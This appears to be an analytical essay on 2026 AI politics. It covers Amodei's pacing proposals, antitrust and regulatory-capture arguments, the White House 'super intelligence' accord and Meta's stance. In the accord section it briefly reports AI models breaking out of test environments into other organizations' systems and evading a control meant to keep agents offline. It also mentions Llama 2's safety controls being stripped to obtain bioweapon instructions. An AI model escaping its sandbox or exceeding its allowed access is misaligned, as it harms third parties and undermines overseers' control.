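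Before the dispute, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of such lawsuits could stop developers from testing models together or sharing information, even when everyone would benefit. An article in Lawfare suggested that, without a new law, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they would judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason. That would probably be enough to protect joint testing. A joint pause is harder to protect, as a later Lawfare article recognized, because it means stopping work on the companies' most profitable products.

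A stronger objection than calling the request a ruse is that a law limiting all the companies would make a waiver unnecessary, because companies that obey such a law are not conspiring. Under a waiver, the developers would negotiate the limits among themselves and could choose ones that suited them. Their talks might also move from safety to prices or hiring, which is why Amodei's word "narrow" matters. If the developers had asked only for a waiver, the comparison with a cartel would be very close. But Amodei also asked for a law, and in November he put nearly all his emphasis on it.

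### Whether regulatory capture fits a pause

Critics often responded to the essay by alleging regulatory capture. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) wrote that the word "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down.

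The economist Alex Tabarrok objects that regulatory capture does not explain support for a pause. Usually, in regulatory capture, established companies get rules that keep newcomers out and continue to operate, as the airlines did in Stigler's example. A pause would stop the leading developers themselves and give everyone behind them time to catch up. A company that wanted to use the government against smaller competitors would ask for expensive paperwork requirements while continuing to train its own models.

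Tabarrok's objection works against the charge of capture, but it doesn't rule out a cartel, whose members limit their own output to earn more. The invented example is a small cartel. Whether Anthropic would be protecting its lead or giving it away depends on what sort of limit it wants.

Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest competitor. If every developer has to wait 60 days after finishing a model before using it to build the next one, they all lose 60 days and Anthropic stays three months ahead. If nobody can train a model above a certain ability until safety research has caught up, Anthropic reaches the limit first and has to stop, and its competitor catches up three months later. If developers cared only about money, the leader would prefer the waiting period and those behind it would prefer the fixed limit.

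Amodei has proposed both. The checkpoints in his September plan come closer to the fixed limit, because a developer without the required certificate would have to wait however far ahead it was. But he also promised that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics had reason to notice that phrase, whether he was reassuring his shareholders or trying to persuade competitors to join him.

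The support of trailing developers complicates the charge of regulatory capture. Musk and Altman both compete with Anthropic, and neither had any reason to help Amodei shield Anthropic from competition. Their endorsements are still consistent with self-interest, since each could expect to catch up if Anthropic had to wait at a checkpoint. Barriers to entry would mostly hurt companies outside the group, such as open-weight developers and anyone planning to build a frontier model later. A pact among the current leaders could hurt these companies without any of the endorsers objecting.

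Google's incentives are more complicated because it makes chips as well as models. If one of the developers in the invented example also makes the chips that the other one buys, a pact saves it 4 on its own chips but reduces its customer's spending by 4. If half of those lost sales would have been profit, the developer loses 2 and is still 2 better off, but if all of them would have been profit, it gains nothing. Google would also gain slightly as a shareholder in Anthropic. It therefore has less financial reason to want a slowdown than a company that only develops models, and less reason to fight one than Nvidia. Hassabis's endorsement is easier to explain by his long-standing worries about AI than by Google's financial interests, though it cost Google nothing.

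### What Anthropic did alone in November

In September Anthropic had promised only to let in evaluators. On November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading, it announced that it would also slow its own work. After training any model that advanced the frontier, the company would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Parekh adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work and had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

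These steps are better evidence of Amodei's beliefs than the September essay was, because no competitor had to match them. By Amodei's account, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay of six weeks or more could erase a good part of Anthropic's lead. The 14 days are less impressive, since he wants the law to require 60 to 90. Amodei also called the measures experiments, not permanent commitments, and in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic announced the measures once it had its investors' money, when slowing down was safer.

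Amodei wrote that developers needed to move slowly enough to get through "this most treacherous stretch of the journey" safely, but he rejected a full pause as impractical and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five main parts. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and block models whose abilities had outgrown their safety measures. By then the White House had encouraged the industry to accept similar evaluators in an accord on superintelligence.

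The government or licensed testers could also stop a company from training a model internally, which the September checkpoint could not do. Amodei now wanted the federal law to be mainly a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Six weeks earlier, his company's leaked bill would have overridden state laws on frontier models. He changed his position after a lot of criticism, and the new one gives Anthropic less protection from regulation. A company seeking a weak federal ceiling would not have made this change unless it had decided that the incoming Congress would never pass one.

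Huang could reasonably cite Anthropic's delay as some support for his argument that companies could hold back without any new law. But Anthropic was in an unusually good position to do so, with more than $100 billion in new money, an operating profit and the leading models, and even then it delayed by only weeks. A company that was behind and losing money would find it much harder to hold back.

Anthropic had no public shares in September, so investors couldn't price in its slowdown until November. Its stock, which had fallen below the $83 offer price the week before, rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites. That added roughly $130 billion to the company's value. Investors might have thought that competitors or Congress would follow, making the slowdown profitable as the cigarette ban was. They might also have been relieved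 that the delay was so short, or glad that a company with dangerous products was taking more care. One morning's trading can't show which explanation is right, but it does show that the announcement didn't scare shareholders away.

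## Meta, Nvidia and the White House accord on super intelligence

On September 29, 2026, 17 days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, he and Huang signed the same one-page statement on AI safety. President Trump had invited technology executives to lunch, and he published the statement that evening as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Altman spoke at an OpenAI conference that day.

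### Four layers of control

The accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Each should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The controls should also stop models from hacking into other people's systems. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks the controls again, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and oversees the fixes.

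Companies already handle their accounts in much the same way. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American public companies to have an independent audit committee, and requires the larger ones to have an outside auditor test the controls over their accounts. But an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, and a federal board inspects the auditors, whereas the accord has no penalties and no timeline. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor to confirm that it follows a weak safety plan.

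Three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents involving their models. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that OpenAI had a mechanism for keeping its agents off the internet, but the model behind the Hugging Face attack got around it. An internal team that tested such mechanisms might have caught the weakness. But on the day of the lunch, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. More internal checking doesn't help if executives ignore the findings. The board committee could help with that if its members are willing to overrule the chief executive.

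### Who wrote it, and the exchange at lunch

Zuckerberg had the idea for the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces it to a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before, where he talked with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. He then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft around before the lunch. In *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Politico's sources called Zuckerberg the chief architect, and two said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Huang also gathered support among the guests. These accounts rely on unnamed people, but two outlets reported the same story from several of them.

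So two men who had largely dismissed talk of existential risk organized the industry's safety pledge. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett offered an explanation for this kind of pledge in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They argued that companies can head off a law by voluntarily doing part of what it would require. People who want the law have to spend time and money organizing for it, and once the industry has given them some of what they want, the rest may not be worth the effort. The companies therefore offer just enough to keep their opponents from organizing. The economists found some support for this in American data on toxic emissions, which fell faster in heavily polluted states where more people belonged to conservation groups.

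The theory fits the timing of the accord. Amodei had just asked for a law, advocacy groups had written to the Senate for mandatory standards, and an election was five weeks away. At the White House that day, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Zuckerberg explained the accord by saying the industry had to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. He may have meant that and also wanted to avoid a law, since a confident public is less likely to demand one.

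Just after the executives agreed to sign, Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings. He replied that it was important to be honest, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Stan (2026) relays in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House*. Both men therefore took the same positions in private as in public. This is mild evidence against the charge that Amodei's warnings are an act for customers, because he wasn't trying to sell Claude subscriptions to the people at that table. The evidence isn't strong, because he could hardly have admitted to exaggerating in front of the president and his main competitors.

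### Why companies that disagreed about law could all sign

The companies disagree about whether the government should have the power to stop them, and the accord does not give it that power. It says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. Amodei could accept that wording because it leaves room for a law, and Huang could because it doesn't call for one.

Most of the practices were also familiar. Deutscher notes that several were already in place at the six companies, and California law already required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks. By Spence's reasoning, a company's promise to do what it already does is a poor signal of belief, so we can infer very little from the signatures about who fears superintelligence.

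Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Zuckerberg called it "a start and an accord that the whole industry could come to", though he has distanced Meta from calls for a slowdown. David Sacks treated it as settling the matter, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's signature thus helped an opponent argue that the law Anthropic wanted was unnecessary. But if Anthropic had refused, it would have had to explain why the company that talks most about safety wouldn't promise outside audits when OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had. It was also weeks away from selling shares and had been fighting the administration for most of the year.

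The day before the Times report, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Read the deal* that Altman said on television, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was signing a document that did not limit how fast any company could develop AI.

Nvidia gave up almost nothing. The four layers could apply to the open-weight models it trains, but nearly all its income comes from hardware, and Huang had already proposed independent safety auditors like those in finance. Trump said that the executives at the lunch had agreed to ease local opposition to data centers by giving money to schools or taking steps to lower energy costs. That agreement may have been worth more to Huang, because it mattered more to Nvidia's sales than any of the four layers.

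Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch, but neither company signed the accord. Both companies had signed the European Union's stricter code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, which Meta refused to sign, so their absence from the accord doesn't show that they object to audits.

### The accord and the pacing plan compared

| | Amodei's September plan | White House accord |
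|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators inside the company who can publish, with some redactions | An auditor or evaluator who reports to the board |
| Enforcement | Governments, by law | The company's own board |
| If a model is dangerous | No release until the developer gets its behavior certified | The company fixes the problem |
| Speed of development | Limits tied to what models can do | No limit |
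| China | Tighter chip controls and talks on a few shared dangers | Nothing |

The accord is weaker on enforcement at every step. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, although a constitution usually has courts to enforce it. He also rejected the international half of Amodei's plan. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, and Trump made clear that he wanted little beyond that, saying, "I didn’t want to do anything, because we’re leading."

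Some invented numbers illustrate the effect on chip demand. Suppose that of every 100 chips a developer uses, 60 train models, 38 serve customers and 2 test models for safety. Huang has said that the compute used for evaluation could grow tenfold. If the accord caused that growth, the developer would need 60 + 38 + 20 = 118 chips. If a pacing law caused the same growth in testing but halved training, it would need 30 + 38 + 20 = 88. Nvidia's sales to that developer would rise by 18% under the accord and fall by 12% under the pacing law.

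Neither number is a forecast. The accord would not lead a developer that already tests thoroughly to buy extra chips, and a developer with idle training chips might use them to serve more customers. But under any assumptions like these, a chip maker that cared only about money would prefer the accord, and would do so more strongly if the accord made a pacing law less likely.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, 11 days after consumers sued four of the developers for allegedly conspiring to slow down. The president's approval doesn't protect them from such suits. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Supreme Court held that government officials' approval was no defense to price-fixing unless Congress had authorized the arrangement. An agreement on how to audit models is much easier to defend than one to fix prices or stop work, so the weak accord carries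 less legal risk than a stronger one would.

### What followed

Trump said at the lunch that a committee of about ten people would monitor the whole effort and that he would soon name someone to oversee the agreement. On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows how outside audits and board committees work, but his new group still had no statutory power to make a company hire an auditor.

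The government's scheme for vetting models before release is separate from the accord and matters more in practice. The White House went over it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others in August but declined to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Outsiders can't easily tell what the companies have done to keep their promises, because the accord has auditors report to a company's board, not the public. METR's examination of Anthropic, published in November, is the sort of outside check the signatories had in mind. But more than two weeks before the lunch, Anthropic had already promised to let evaluators in, so the examination can't be credited to the accord.

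### Zuckerberg's record on superintelligence and regulation

Meta has opposed most rules on frontier models, even though Zuckerberg says the company is building superintelligence and has spent accordingly. This suggests that believing in superintelligence does not necessarily make people want to regulate it.

Zuckerberg dismissed fears of AI long before Meta had a frontier model to protect. In 2017 he called people who drummed up doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible", which started a public quarrel with Musk. At the closed Senate forum of September 2023, he raised his hand for regulation with everyone else. But when the activist Tristan Harris told the room that his group had stripped the safety controls from Meta's Llama 2 for $800 and got instructions for a biological weapon, Zuckerberg answered that people could find the same information online.

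In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would build general intelligence and release it openly, and would have about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. That July, in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he argued that open models are safer because more people can examine them, and that large institutions running them could hold off smaller bad actors. He also gave business reasons. Meta doesn't sell access to its models, so giving them away doesn't hurt its revenue, and he didn't want the company to depend on a competitor's AI as it had depended on Apple's phones.

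Advertising brought in about 98% of Meta's $164.5 billion in revenue in 2024. In Stigler's terms, AI models are a complement to that business, because they help people make posts and advertisers make and target ads. A company wants its complements to be cheap. Meta's free models also weakened OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell theirs, without hurting its advertising business.

Meta then fell behind, and Llama 4 disappointed many developers in April 2025. Two months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg wrote in his July essay *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The division released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026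 without publishing its weights.

Zuckerberg had said in 2024 that Meta might keep a model closed if its abilities changed in some important way, so keeping Muse Spark closed wasn't simply a broken promise. But Muse Spark was not clearly more dangerous than the open models Chinese developers were releasing. Zuckerberg's position on openness changed after Meta had just spent a fortune on researchers, which gave it more reason to want a return from their work.

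Zuckerberg's position on regulation changed much less, which is odd given Meta's stated reasons for it. In 2024 the company's main complaint about SB 1047 was that the bill made unrealistic demands of open-weight developers. Yet Meta put tens of millions of dollars into state elections as it closed its models, when it should have become friendlier to regulation if that complaint had been the real obstacle. In July 2025, less than two weeks before the superintelligence essay, it had also refused to sign the European code of practice, citing legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which Meta could also have done.

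The European code and the accord both provide for outside evaluation of frontier models. Companies use the code to show that they comply with a law that regulators can enforce with large fines, but nobody can fine a company for ignoring the accord. Zuckerberg declined to sign the code but drafted the accord, so he seems to object less to the safety practices than to a government that can compel them.

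A sincere belief could lead someone to that position. In the 2025 essay, Zuckerberg said he planned to give everyone a personal superintelligence and that others in the industry wanted to direct it centrally. Someone who fears concentrated power more than accidents might well distrust licenses. This argument was more persuasive when Meta was publishing its best models. Meta now decides who can use Muse Spark and on what terms, so it has some of the central control he warned about.

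Competitive position doesn't explain Zuckerberg's stance very well either. A developer that has fallen behind should welcome a slowdown that binds the leaders, and Musk, who was also behind, endorsed Amodei's plan. Zuckerberg didn't, although advertising revenue would have made a pause easier for Meta than for OpenAI. Perhaps he expected to overtake the leaders by spending more. He may also have worried that a new AI regulator would go on to regulate Meta's chatbots and social networks, which have far more users than any frontier developer's research models and have already got the company into trouble with legislators. Or he may think the danger is small, as he did in 2017.

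His willingness to spend on superintelligence is better documented. In September 2025 he told a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow would be a bigger risk if superintelligence arrived in three years rather than five. Few people would risk that much money if they doubted superintelligence was coming, so he apparently believes that it is near, but not that it calls for new law.

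Some of the people building superintelligence for Zuckerberg disagree with him. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July petition on pacing, although he works on the same project as Zuckerberg and also gains if Meta's shares rise. Zhao came from OpenAI, so he may have had this concern before he joined Meta.

### Renaming AI "super intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump signed an order called *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which made "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications. The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Trump also asked Congress to write the term into law. *AISN #83* warns that "super intelligence" in the accord simply means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

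Axios reported that Huang was leading the push for the new name. He used it repeatedly on a White House panel and corrected himself when he said "AI," adding, "I am going to get good at this."

The simplest explanation for the order is that Trump dislikes the word "artificial". He said so at an AI event in July 2025, more than a year before the order, and asked for a different name because the technology was "genius". He also enjoys renaming things, and Stanciuc's headline lists the order alongside the renaming of a gulf and a lake. This is the best-supported explanation of Trump's role, but it doesn't explain Huang's enthusiasm.

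Huang may have seen a sales opportunity. Selling hardware for "super intelligence" sounds more essential than selling it for "artificial intelligence", and he had announced three weeks earlier that AGI had arrived. His leading role fits this motive, but it also fits a wish to please a president who decides what Nvidia may export. Nobody has published a memo or conversation that would show which mattered to him.

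The new name could also have been an attempt to escape the unpopularity of "AI", which voters had come to associate with data centers and lost jobs. The lunch was supposed to address Americans' fears. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the choice of "superintelligence" counts against it. The word was probably a poor one for calming the public, because researchers had used it for decades in arguments about how machines might wipe people out.

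A more suspicious reading is that the name makes opponents' demands harder to state. In October 2025, campaigners asked for a ban on developing superintelligence. If the law defines that word to cover all AI, such a ban would also apply to spam filters. Huang was already broadening the word before the order, when he said that superintelligence existed in narrow fields such as driving. But the only evidence that anyone planned this effect is that some people would benefit from it. Lawmakers could also easily avoid the problem by defining the systems they mean by compute or capabilities, as most of their bills already do.

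The people who adopted the term "super intelligence" most eagerly did not fear what it used to mean. Trump had called the danger a hoax two weeks before he signed the order, and Huang said there was zero chance that the world would end by 2030.
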